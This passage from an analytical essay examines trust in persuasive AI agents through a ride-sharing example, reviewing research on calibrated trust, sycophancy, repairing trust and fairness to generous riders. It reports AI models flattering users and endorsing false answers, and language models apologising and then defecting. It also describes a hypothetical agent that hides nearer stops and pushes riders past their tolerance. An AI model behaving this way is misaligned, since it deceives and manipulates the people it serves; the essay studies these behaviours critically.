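### From beliefs about the trusted party to its actual qualities

The 1995 model concerns what the truster believes, so a skilled fraudster could score highly on all three qualities. In *Wasabi*, Singh and Singh (2022) adapted the model to describe the trusted party itself. They define ability as promoting the truster's goals, benevolence as promoting her interests, and integrity as promoting her values.

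They also make trustworthiness relative to a truster, a context and a purpose. The ride-sharing agent might be trustworthy when it chooses a stop for a healthy commuter at noon, but not when it chooses one for a passenger with low vision after dark. It would not be a trustworthy source of diabetes advice for either of them. A label that only calls the agent "trustworthy" would leave out these differences, which riders need to know.

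Integrity is less clear in this version. Singh and Singh describe it in one place as promoting the truster's values and in another as respecting society's. Suppose a rider wants the van to avoid a neighbourhood because of who lives there. An agent that agreed would promote her values but violate society's. Singh and Singh would presumably put society's values first, since one of their examples of poor integrity is landlords who lied to a Black couple, saying no flats were available.

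#### Evidence from the courts

Singh and Singh support their account with ten American legal cases. They argue that verdicts show what people understand by trustworthiness better than surveys about imaginary situations do, because lawyers have contested the facts and a jury or judge has deliberated with real money or freedom at stake. This is a fair point about the quality of the deliberation, but courts decide who is liable, and a person can be untrustworthy without owing anyone damages. They also chose the cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do more to clarify the model than to test it.

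Two of the cases show duties in conflict. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the US Supreme Court protected the notes of a police officer's therapist from disclosure, even though the officer had killed someone and the notes might have harmed her defence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held that her parents could sue over the failure to warn her. A therapist therefore owes the patient confidentiality, but the duty to protect a stranger whose life is in danger may outweigh it.

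Singh and Singh conclude that an agent facing such a conflict should compare how severe the possible harms are. The comparison was easy in *Tarasoff* because one of the harms was a death. It is harder when one rider would get wet and another might be late for work, and severity alone does not settle how far the agent may press the first rider to help the second. (An agent that persuades its user for someone else's benefit faces this conflict all the time.)

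*Meinhard v. Salmon* concerns duties that grow with a relationship. Meinhard supplied much of the money for a twenty-year hotel lease, and Salmon managed the business. Shortly before the lease ended, the owner, who did not know about Meinhard, offered Salmon a new deal, and Salmon took it without telling his partner. In 1928 New York's highest court gave Meinhard nearly half of the new venture. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such partners owe each other not only honesty but "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive".

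Singh and Singh draw the lesson that the longer and more deeply an AI system deals with someone, the more it must do for her interests and for society's values. Length seems to matter less than depth. A guest who had stayed at the hotel for twenty years would not have become Salmon's partner. Salmon owed Meinhard more because Meinhard had entrusted his money to Salmon and could not see what Salmon was doing with it. A rider is in a somewhat similar position once the agent has a record of three years of her refusals, and its operator should then meet a higher standard than on her first day, when the agent had only her address.

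Another case shows a tension between benevolence and privacy. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, an eleven-year-old kicked a schoolmate in the shin, unaware of an earlier injury, and the court held him liable for the serious infection that followed. Singh and Singh infer that a trustworthy AI system should learn about the truster's circumstances. The parallel is loose, since kicking someone is already wrong and suggesting a walk is not. Still, an agent has to know about a rider's bad knee to take it into account, while an operator that protects her privacy will avoid collecting facts about her health. Letting her set a distance limit eases this conflict, because she need not say why she wants it.

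### A scorecard for the ride-sharing agent

Companies usually define trustworthy AI by a list of properties, such as robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy. Singh and Singh compared two such lists, from Deloitte and IBM, with their own model and judged that most of the properties concern ability. They found that the law emphasises integrity most and ability least. They estimated by intuition how much each property contributes to ability, benevolence and integrity. Still, such lists plausibly neglect benevolence, because a system could be robust, explainable and secure while working against the person using it.

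To make the gaps easier to find, Singh and Mayer pair each of the three qualities with each of four terms from the US National Science Foundation, which deliberately left them undefined. They define fairness as how a system distributes good outcomes between groups and ethics, narrowly, as whether it favours those who deserve it. Accountability means giving justifications and correcting mistakes, and transparency means making decisions clear. They call the choice of terms arguably idiosyncratic.

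Each of the twelve combinations has its own questions. For a bank's mortgage software, benevolence and ethics together lead to the question of whether the system looks for mitigating circumstances when an applicant has missed payments. Integrity and ethics lead to the question of whether it turns information that applicants volunteered against them. A short version for the ride-sharing agent, as its designers describe it, might read:

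| | Fairness | Ethics | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Knows the weather and time of day, but not which crossings are unsafe | In its tested form, cannot tell an urgent trip from an errand | Has no record of reasons for an auditor to read | Shows the stop and the path, but not why it chose that distance |
| **Benevolence** | Gets the longest walks from riders who refuse least | Spares riders with a recorded disability | Learns from refusals, but does not ask what was wrong | Lets the rider decline, but offers only one other stop |
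| **Integrity** | Has no check on which groups walk furthest | Turns answers about walks into a persuasion profile | Has no separate check that an appeal is true | Has no screen that shows the rider her profile |

The grid shows a fairness problem that is easy to miss when looking at a single rider. In the simulations, the prosocial rider accepted far longer walks than the competitive one. A service that relies on kindness therefore burdens the kindest riders most, and some of them may also be the least likely to complain. The karma points that Sundaresan and colleagues imagine would partly make up for this burden.

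Singh and Mayer suggest measuring trustworthiness by adding up the answers across rows or columns. A single total for the whole grid would be misleading. If each passed question earns one point, an agent that passes every question about ability and integrity but fails every one about benevolence scores 8 out of 12. An agent with one failure in each column, spread over all three rows, gets the same score. Yet Mayer and colleagues held that a perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust, so an operator should report each row separately and worry most about the lowest.

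### When the three qualities come apart

Separate rows make sense only if a system can have one quality without another. Singh and Mayer show this for benevolence and integrity with the example of a bank whose software favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who disapprove of this discrimination may think the system has low integrity but is benevolent towards them. If the software instead favoured under-represented groups, an applicant from another group might approve of the principle and still see that it worked against him.

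The example depends on a change in the meaning of benevolence. In the 1995 model, benevolence implied a personal attachment, as between mentor and junior colleague, but a loan applicant has no such relationship with a bank's software. Singh and Mayer therefore borrow a broader definition from a study of Americans' trust in their federal government, that benevolence means caring about the truster and people like her. This definition can apply to a van service with thousands of passengers, but it is also weaker, because a service can care about riders in general and still ask too much of one of them.

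A persuader can also be able and honest but indifferent. Mayer and colleagues describe a possible mentor with excellent skills and a spotless reputation who has no particular attachment to the junior employee. They doubt that the employee would tell him about her mistakes, since he might use what she said to help the company at her expense. Similarly, a van agent might always find safe stops, tell only the truth and keep data private, but have a reward that depends only on metres. It might then ask a rider to walk 400 metres when 150 would have been enough to avoid the detour. The rider could believe everything it told her, but she would be unwise to treat its suggestion as advice about how far she should walk.

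For a persuasive agent, "ability" covers two different skills. Skill at finding stops gives the rider a reason to trust the agent, but skill at changing her mind does so only if she also has reason to think its aim is good. Singh and Mayer make a similar point about systems that people regard as hostile. When software is meant to catch rule-breakers, the people it might catch will trust it less as it improves. Singh and Mayer ask whether prisoners would feel the same as library visitors about a robot that leads people to safety, and whether prisoners might trust a more sophisticated robot less. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower trust depending on benevolence, even though the two are separate qualities.

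### Whether software can be trusted at all

Many philosophers would object that it makes no sense to score software for benevolence. They rely on a distinction between trust and mere reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, and someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, who supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk, were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

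Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied this distinction to artificial intelligence by comparing three accounts of trust:

- On the **rational** account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what one expects, whatever their motive.
- On the **affective** account, the trusted party must also act from goodwill and be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it.
- On the **normative** account, it must act from a commitment to the truster, and others must be able to hold it responsible.

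AI can satisfy the rational account, since people can be confident in its competence and vulnerable to what it does. But Ryan denies that this is trust. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats women decently only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they do not trust him. AI fails the affective account because nothing matters to it, and the normative account because nobody can sensibly blame it. Ryan therefore prefers the term "reliable AI". He fears that calling software trustworthy lets the companies behind it escape responsibility. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medical systems, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human.

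The distinction matters in practice because goodwill protects people in situations that nobody foresaw. If a passenger told a kind driver that she felt faint, he would stop asking her to walk, even if no rule mentioned fainting. The bandit algorithm would select another appeal. Ryan wrote about narrow systems like this, and a current language model would probably respond sensibly. That reduces the practical gap, but it does not show that the passenger matters to the model, or that anyone could hold the model responsible for a bad response.

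Mayer and colleagues' model concerns perceptions. It requires only that the truster perceive the other party as acting with volition, so it might seem to avoid the dispute. By this standard, a farmer who takes a risk on the weather does not trust it, but a rider who thinks the agent has intentions could trust the agent. Ryan answers a similar proposal by saying that such trust is real but misplaced. This seems right about the bandit, which has no intentions towards anyone.

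Another defence, from the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, does not require goodwill. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an artefact's functions give it norms to fulfil. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have obligations in the relevant sense, though it accepts that honesty applies to AI systems that people treat as fit to be trusted, as Anthropic proposes for Claude. A persuasive agent raises a further difficulty, because if its designers built it to maximise metres, it fulfils that function by pressing riders as hard as it can. Simion and Kelp could appeal to a different function, such as the benefit to riders that keeps the service in use, but then someone has to decide which function counts.

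### Trusting the organisation behind the agent

Singh and Mayer respond to the problem of goodwill by treating the whole sociotechnical system, rather than the AI agent alone, as the trusted party. Describing an agent as if it had a mind, they argue, hides the people and organisations that shape its behaviour, just as saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer hides the person who set it. The van service's benevolence lies in how its software, managers and rules together treat riders' interests.

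Ryan accepts much of this. He allows that people can trust a company, and says that eBay's users rely on its algorithms but may trust eBay. He rejects only the claim that they also trust the software. This disagreement is small, and it matters less to a rider than the shared view that someone has to answer for what the agent does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept talk of trust in institutions only if it shares important features with trust between people. Trust in a city shares several of them. A city can make a promise, know that people are counting on it, accept blame and pay compensation, so it satisfies the normative account fairly well. Its goodwill is more doubtful. Individual officials may care about riders, but the city's concern for them can disappear with a change of contractor or budget. The political scientist Russell Hardin held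 that trust requires a belief that the other party's interests include one's own. On that view, a contract that paid the operator for keeping riders content as well as for filling vans would help.

But a rider normally sees only the agent. She cannot easily tell whether an unsafe stop was the fault of the city, the map supplier or Via, which runs the service. In the 1995 model, people learn whom to trust from the results of earlier risks. This works badly if the rider credits or blames the wrong party. She may lose trust in a helpful driver because the agent made a bad suggestion, or come to trust the operator because the agent is polite.

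Her experience can also go out of date without warning. Suppose the agent has made considerate suggestions for two years because its reward included her satisfaction. Those two years are evidence of how the operator chose to set the reward, and the operator could remove satisfaction from it overnight without changing the agent's name, voice or sentences. A human mentor's character rarely changes so fast.

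*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains a distinction that applies here, between trust that fits the trusted party and trust that the truster has good reason to hold. A rider who trusts a decent operator only because its app is friendly has been lucky. Reports on the operator's performance would give her better reasons, especially if someone independent checked them. (How far friendliness and other features of design raise trust is a matter for experiments.)

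An operator that wants riders to judge it fairly should make itself visible. The app could name the organisation that sets the agent's goals, give riders a person to complain to, and tell them when the reward changes. Its suggestions could also make clear who is making the request, as in "The city is asking whether you could walk to Nash Street". Wording such as "I'd love it if you walked today" attributes the request to a program that has no stake in the answer.

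## What raises users' trust, and whether the trust is deserved

An operator can quickly reword its agent's messages. If the new wording makes riders trust the agent more, they may accept more suggestions, even though the stops are no safer and the reasons for walking are no better. Trust helps riders when the agent deserves it, because they can act on good suggestions without checking each one. An operator that judges its agent by how many suggestions riders accept benefits from their trust even when it is undeserved, so it has a motive to raise trust without earning it.

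Psychologists have long expected trust to make persuasion easier. In the theories that Vonschallen and colleagues review, persuasion depends on people's attitude to the speaker as well as their view of the argument. In an online study with 594 participants, Metzger, Miller and colleagues found that a mock-up chatbot was more persuasive with people who trusted it more (*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, 2024).

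### Calibrated trust and trustworthiness cues

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. A rider who trusts too much may walk to an unsafe stop, and one who trusts too little may refuse a short, safe walk that would have helped everyone. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) takes two related ideas from research on automation. Resolution means trust changes when the system's quality changes, as when a rider relies less on the agent after dark because its knowledge of crossings is poor. Specificity means she can trust the agent's map and still doubt its reasons.

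Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. In their MATCH model, Liao and Sundar group an AI model's real attributes under ability, benevolence and integrity. The system displays cues to these attributes in its output, in information about how it works, and in the design of its interface. Users either examine the cues carefully or apply a mental shortcut. For example, some people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and others are impressed by numbers. Trust can therefore go wrong because a cue misrepresents the system or because the user misreads an accurate cue.

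Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads the intended users to calibrated trust. Suppose the van app shows a badge on stops that the city has inspected. The badge is truthful if an inspector went to the stop, and relevant because it concerns safety. But if riders assume that the city has also inspected the route to the stop, even an accurate badge will mislead them, and their trust won't be calibrated.

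Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that are expensive to provide, such as independent audits, because dishonest companies will find these harder to fake. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a signal is reliable if only an animal with the advertised quality can produce it. A reliable cue must therefore be hard for an unsafe service to obtain, as well as expensive. A rich company with an unsafe service can pay for an impressive safety report, but it would have trouble passing an audit. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that small companies may be unable to afford such cues.

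### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most studies measure trust by questionnaire. One common questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, separates performance trust (whether the system is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) from moral trust (which includes whether it is truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity and goodwill). Other studies observe behaviour, such as whether people follow the system's answer or choose to use the system again.

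Neither method shows whether the trust is deserved, because both collect data only about the user. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise research on explainable AI for relying on general trust ratings without comparing them with the system's performance. In their study, 418 British participants evaluated 15 cases of skin lesions with an AI's help, after receiving different examples and warnings about its limits. A design like this can separate what people expected of the AI from what they experienced.

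### Rahman and Adaji's four pairs of designs

In 2025, Rahman and Adaji, in *Assessing Trustworthiness in Persuasive Prototypes*, tested whether ethical features make persuasive apps look more trustworthy. They based the features on advice from 14 interface designers and drew two versions of a screen for each of four features:

- **Transparency:** one book recommendation came with a "Learn More" button that explained it and a way to give feedback. The other came with neither.
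- **Consent:** one screen summarised the terms in bullet points and let users grant permissions separately. The other showed a long block of text with no way to decline.
- **Autonomy:** one subscription offer gave its options equal prominence and had a clear "Skip" button. The other highlighted the monthly plan and faded the button for closing the offer.
- **Privacy and security:** one water-tracking app displayed an icon for compliance with the GDPR and let users download or delete their data. The other only let them save it.

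The 449 participants, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, rated the designs on a seven-point trust scale. They also said which version they preferred and which seemed more ethical and trustworthy.

| Feature | Trust rating with it | Trust rating without it | Preferred the version with it | Found that version more ethical and trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5.2 | 5.1 | 66% | 65.7% |
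| Consent | 5.2 | 5.1 | 59.5% | 57.9% |
| Autonomy | 5.2 | 5.0 | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Privacy and security | 5.1 | 5.0 | 62.8% | 56.6% |

The ratings barely differ. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.2 points, so even the 0.2-point gap for autonomy is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The paper's abstract says that transparency "significantly enhances trust", but its limitations section states that the study reported no significance tests or effect sizes.

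The preferences are firmer evidence. If all 449 people had chosen at random, a 66% majority would be practically impossible, and even a 56.6% majority would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives both designs a 5 still has to pick one, and that choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Seeing both versions also draws attention to the difference, whereas a rider who sees only one van app may never notice that it lacks a "Learn More" button.

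We cannot judge from the experiment whether any of this trust was deserved, because the apps were only drawings. They had no recommendation algorithm for the explanation to describe and no data for users to delete. If the GDPR icon raised trust, it did so without any actual compliance, and it would presumably work as well for a company that broke the law. The privacy design also offered users in-app currency for reading about data rules, so some of them may simply have liked the reward.

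The ranking of the features is also uncertain. Rahman and Adaji call transparency the most influential, but autonomy had the largest gap in ratings. *Exploring ethics and trust in persuasive technologies* (Rahman, 2025) used a statistical model of survey answers and identified autonomy and security as the key influences on trust. It also found that age, gender and technical expertise mattered. That is a reason for caution about the Wilson study, because nine in ten of its 449 participants were between 25 and 44 and only 8% considered themselves novices with technology.

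### Explanations of integrity, and disclaimers

In a 2024 study by Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues, 160 participants estimated the calories in plates of food and had to decide how far to rely on an AI agent's help. The agent's explanations were designed to show integrity by being honest about what it could do, describing how it reached its decision, or pointing out possible biases in its data or algorithm. Participants' trust was most often appropriate when the agent pointed out possible biases. But the explanations focused on honesty were better at building the trust that people reported and at restoring it after it had fallen.

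An operator that chose explanations by their trust ratings would therefore have picked the wrong kind. A statement about bias perhaps helps by showing people where to be careful. The van app could similarly display, "Our map has no information about street lighting on this route."

General disclaimers seem to affect trust much less. Metzger and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the chatbot might give inaccurate or false information, and the warning did not affect their trust. An authoritative writing style did raise it. So if a company's AI writes authoritatively, users could trust it more than they should, even if the company displays the usual notice that the AI can make mistakes.

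### Flattery

AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. It is a particular risk with persuasive agents, because an AI fitness coach that excuses every missed session may win more trust than one that asks about them.

The best-known experiments are by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and their collaborators. Their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the 2026 version in *Science* reported three, with 2,405. The researchers first measured sycophancy in 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

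In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined a conflict and wrote a letter to the other person in it. These letters are the closest the researchers came to measuring behaviour. After a critical reply, 75% of writers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

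Yet people trusted the flattering version more. In the live conversations, performance trust was 8% higher, moral trust 9% higher, and the stated likelihood of returning 13% higher. Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often when describing the two versions, which suggests that many mistook agreement for impartiality.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, however. One version took the user's side and the other condemned them, so the gap in trust may partly reflect annoyance at the condemning version. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval.

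Later work suggests that people like agreement up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels, from critical to glorifying. Trust and perceived competence rose with moderate validation and fell when the reply became flattery. The chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment may have been nearer the middle of this scale than the top, since it defended users without necessarily flattering them.

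A chatbot's tone also affects users' trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting reduced trust in the complimentary chatbot but raised it in the neutral one. People can also lose trust in a chatbot when they can check its claims. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a task-based study with 100 participants, those who used a sycophantic model that endorsed false answers relied on it only 58% of the time, and their reported trust fell.

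Users seem to trust an agent less when they notice its sycophancy, such as lavish praise or a plain factual error. A persuasive agent that calmly agrees with a user about things nobody can check is more likely to gain trust it hasn't earned. Many users may never notice a problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that only about 1.3% of the online discussions it analysed mentioned sycophancy damaging trust in ChatGPT.

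The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting share prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked with it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, contrary to what 82% of 249 surveyed experts had predicted.

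Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from AI and discount it, so that only an unusual amount distorts their choices. If so, experienced users are fairly well calibrated about flattery, although it is probably easier to discount when it concerns a share forecast than when it concerns a family quarrel. The researchers also found no sign that flattery made unwelcome information easier to accept, which is relevant to the design of health coaches.

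### When trust falls but influence does not

In the experiments on flattery, lowering people's trust did not protect them from being influenced. In one, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but flattery influenced both groups about equally. The warning banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also lowered trust but not influence. The banners didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, which may be why people were still influenced.

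These results do not refute Metzger and colleagues, who studied a chatbot that discussed a subject rather than the user's own conduct. But they do mean that users who report low trust in an agent may still be vulnerable to it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, so a questionnaire about a persuasive agent should at least measure perceived objectivity separately.

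### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Single conversations cannot show how trust develops. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. One group used no AI. The others had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o about personal matters in which approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed any approving language from its replies. This gave them the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

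People with the flattering version felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. The study did not show the benefits that feeling understood by another person often brings, such as greater intellectual humility.

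In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. An operator that judges its health coach by how many users return would therefore reward flattery.

Another of the team's experiments, with 1,099 people, had more reassuring results. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering version blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral version, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' study may therefore have occurred because the critical chatbot prompted people to reconsider, although blaming someone less is not the same as being ready to apologise.

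### After a breach of trust

Whether a party can regain trust depends partly on what it did wrong. In a 2004 study, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When the alleged fault was ignorance of the rules, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When it was deliberate cheating, the denial worked better. The usual explanation is that people expect even competent colleagues to make some mistakes, but treat one dishonest act as evidence of bad character, which an apology then confirms. Guilty people can also deny the charge, so the trust a denial restores may be undeserved.

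Robots seem to gain less from denial. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. As breaches accumulate, apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore the robot's perceived ability and integrity. Promises are also risky, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks one than after simpler attempts at repair. So unless the operator has removed a road crossing from its routes, a van app should not promise a rider that it will never send her across that road again.

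A language model's apology may be unconnected to what the model does next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines this in games where a model can apologise after a bad outcome and then choose whether to cooperate. A model may give "repair trust" as its reason for apologising and then defect. Language models can produce apologies effortlessly, so apologies are weak cues in Liao and Sundar's sense.

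An apology and a better estimate next time are a reasonable response if the van comes late because the agent misjudged the traffic. But an apology from the same agent should not reassure riders who discover that the app had been hiding nearer stops to save the van a detour. The operator would have to show riders the hidden stops, change the reward that led the agent to hide them, and let an outsider confirm the change. Compensation would help show that the operator takes the breach seriously, but riders' trust should not recover fully until the fault is fixed.

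### How to detect undeserved trust

Average trust scores, acceptance rates and return visits cannot detect undeserved trust, because all of them rise when an agent deceives people successfully. Liao and Sundar describe a better test, which is to change the real quality of the system and see whether users' trust changes with it. For the van service, this means comparing how often riders accept good and bad suggestions. A bad one might lead across an unlit road, or ask for 400 metres when 150 would have avoided the detour. Suppose an operator tries two styles of wording, with equal numbers of good and bad suggestions, and gets these results:

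| Wording | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Friendly | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The friendly wording raises overall acceptance from 55% to 80%, but it also makes riders much worse at telling bad suggestions from good ones, and they accept three-quarters of the bad ones. The operator should run such a test with volunteers planning imaginary trips, because sending passengers to unsafe stops would be wrong. It can also study mistakes the agent has already made, provided that whoever grades the suggestions does not know which ones riders accepted.

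The reverse test keeps the service the same and changes only a cue, such as the agent's tone or a privacy icon. If trust rises, the increase is not due to a better service. It may still be harmless if riders had trusted a good service too little, so the operator needs both tests to interpret it.

A third check concerns integrity. After a rider accepts a suggestion, the app can tell her how it chose it and ask whether she would accept it again. If many riders say no, their trust depended on not knowing how the app chose. The operator should repeat the question months later, because the three-week study suggests that attachment to an agent can grow even if its advice doesn't improve.

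Riders cannot detect some faults however carefully they look, such as the app leaving out a nearer stop or the operator changing a reward overnight. If volunteers accept suggestions from an honest and a dishonest version of the agent equally often, advising riders to be more careful will not help. Someone with access to the agent's records has to check the agent for them.

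## Persuading a user for someone else's benefit

Even if an audit of the ride-sharing agent's records showed that every stop was safe and every message true, a rider could still object that the agent kept asking her to walk so that other people would not have to. In the trust model, benevolence means care for the truster's own interests. A private coach can show it by working only for his client, but a persuasive agent often works for others as well, such as a city, an employer, an advertiser or the other passengers.

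### The user's goal, a public good and the operator's profit

A smoker who downloads an app to help her quit has chosen the goal, and the company can earn its money by helping her reach it. Their interests conflict only once she has stopped smoking and the company wants her to renew her subscription. An app designed for her benefit would then tell her that she no longer needs it.

A rider who walks so that the van can collect a dialysis patient serves a public good. She may care about that good, but she opened the app to book a ride, and she has to walk while other people get most of the benefit. An agent can ask this of her and still be benevolent, much as a considerate bus driver can ask a passenger to give up a seat. The driver doesn't put that passenger's interests above everyone else's, but he limits what he asks out of regard for them. He picks someone who looks able to stand, asks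 once and accepts a refusal.

A travel chatbot whose company earns commission on some flights serves that company's profit. The user benefits if the flight that pays the company most also suits her. The chatbot can be benevolent only if the company keeps the commission from affecting the chatbot's advice.

Many agents serve several of these purposes at once. An employer's fitness app may make a worker healthier and also reduce the company's insurance costs. A shared stop in Wilson helps other passengers and saves the operator fuel. The operator must therefore decide what the agent should do when the purposes diverge. For instance, if the van has empty seats and nobody is waiting, the agent should not ask a rider to walk to a shared stop for the sake of passengers in need.

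### How far the simulated riders walk

The ride-sharing simulation shows an agent asking too much of one person. Sundaresan and colleagues set how far each simulated rider would tolerate walking in each of six conditions. The altruistic rider, a woman in her early seventies, tolerates 350 metres on a sunny morning, 300 on a sunny afternoon and 50 on a sunny evening. In the rain, she tolerates 100, 100 and 20 metres at the same times of day, which brings her average across all six conditions to 153 metres. The table compares such averages, calculated from the paper's tables, with the walks the agent obtained when its reward included satisfaction.

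| Rider | Average tolerance | Average accepted walk | Walk as a share of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive man, early thirties | 175 m | 160 m | 91% |
| Individualistic girl, 16 | 205 m | 194 m | 95% |
| Moderate woman, mid-forties | 233 m | 207 m | 89% |
| Prosocial man, early fifties | 258 m | 298 m | 116% |
| Altruistic woman, early seventies | 153 m | 299 m | 195% |

The altruistic woman has the lowest tolerance of the five and walks the furthest.

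This comparison is fair only if the six conditions are equally common, and its meaning depends on how the averages treat refusals. The paper states neither, but one can infer both from the results for the untrained agent. Assume that this agent asks for distances spread evenly between 0 and 500 metres, that each condition is equally common, and that a refusal counts as zero metres. Assume also that the competitive man accepts anything up to 25% above his tolerance, which is where the paper divides small requests from medium ones. He tolerates 300 metres in the sun and 50 in the rain, so he would accept up to 375 and 62.5:

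- acceptance rate: ½ × (375/500 + 62.5/500) = 43.8%;
- average walk: ½ × (375² + 62.5²)/1,000 = 72.3 metres.

The paper reports 44.0% and 73.0 metres. The same assumptions give the reported 47% and 95 metres for the individualistic girl. The moderate woman's results also match if she accepts up to 75% above her tolerance, as do the two generous riders' results if they accept everything.

The "average accepted walk" is therefore almost certainly an average over all requests, including refused ones. When the competitive man accepts, he walks about 257 metres (160 divided by his acceptance rate of 62%), not far short of the altruistic woman's 299. But he makes nearly all these walks in the sun, when he tolerates 300 metres, and he refuses anything much longer than he likes. The woman accepts in all conditions. On a rainy evening, when she tolerates 20 metres, the untrained agent asks her to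 walk 250 on average, and she almost always agrees. Sundaresan and colleagues write that an agent should not ask a woman to walk further in the dark for someone else's sake, but neither of their reward formulas includes this rule.

The untrained agent already gets 250 metres of walking from the altruistic woman, and training adds only 49. Most of the result therefore comes from the acceptance rule, which the researchers wrote. The simulation shows that an agent of this design has little to restrain it when a person rarely refuses, but it cannot be used to predict how far generous people will walk.

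### Whether generous riders should do more

Each agent in the simulation dealt with a single rider, so it could learn how far to ask that rider to walk but not which riders to ask. A working service would have to decide both. Sundaresan and colleagues suggest combining the agent with an optimiser and making the suggestions that riders are likely to accept and that most help the whole system. Under this rule, each time a rider agreed, the system would become more likely to ask them again, so most requests would go to people who had agreed before. A rider who refused a few times would soon be picked up at the door without being asked to walk.

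One can reply that generous people value helping, so an agent that spared them would deprive them of something. The focus groups give this reply some support. One rider said, "We don't need no incentives, just to help somebody out." But the participants had limits. One recalled walking four or five blocks and added that "for somebody who has a bad leg, that's a lot". They also had particular kinds of people in mind, such as a person in a wheelchair with a doctor's appointment. A rider who gladly walks for that passenger may be less glad to learn that her walk let a healthy thirty-year-old man board at his door.

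The reply also assumes that people accept because they want to help, when some may accept because they find it hard to say no. An operator could check by showing frequent walkers how often they walk compared with other riders and asking whether they want to continue, or by making refusal easier and seeing whether they still accept. If they do, the operator has no reason to stop them, but their willingness does not make the arrangement fair. A colleague who enjoys organising the office party may still resent everyone else assuming she will do it every year.

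### Caps, rotation and disclosure

The simplest protection is to cap requests at each rider's stated tolerance. If the agent asked the five simulated riders for exactly what they tolerate in each condition, they would all accept under the inferred rules. The average walk would fall by about 12%, from 232 metres to 205. The altruistic woman's walks would be roughly half as long, and the three least generous riders would contribute slightly more because the agent would no longer provoke refusals by asking for too much.

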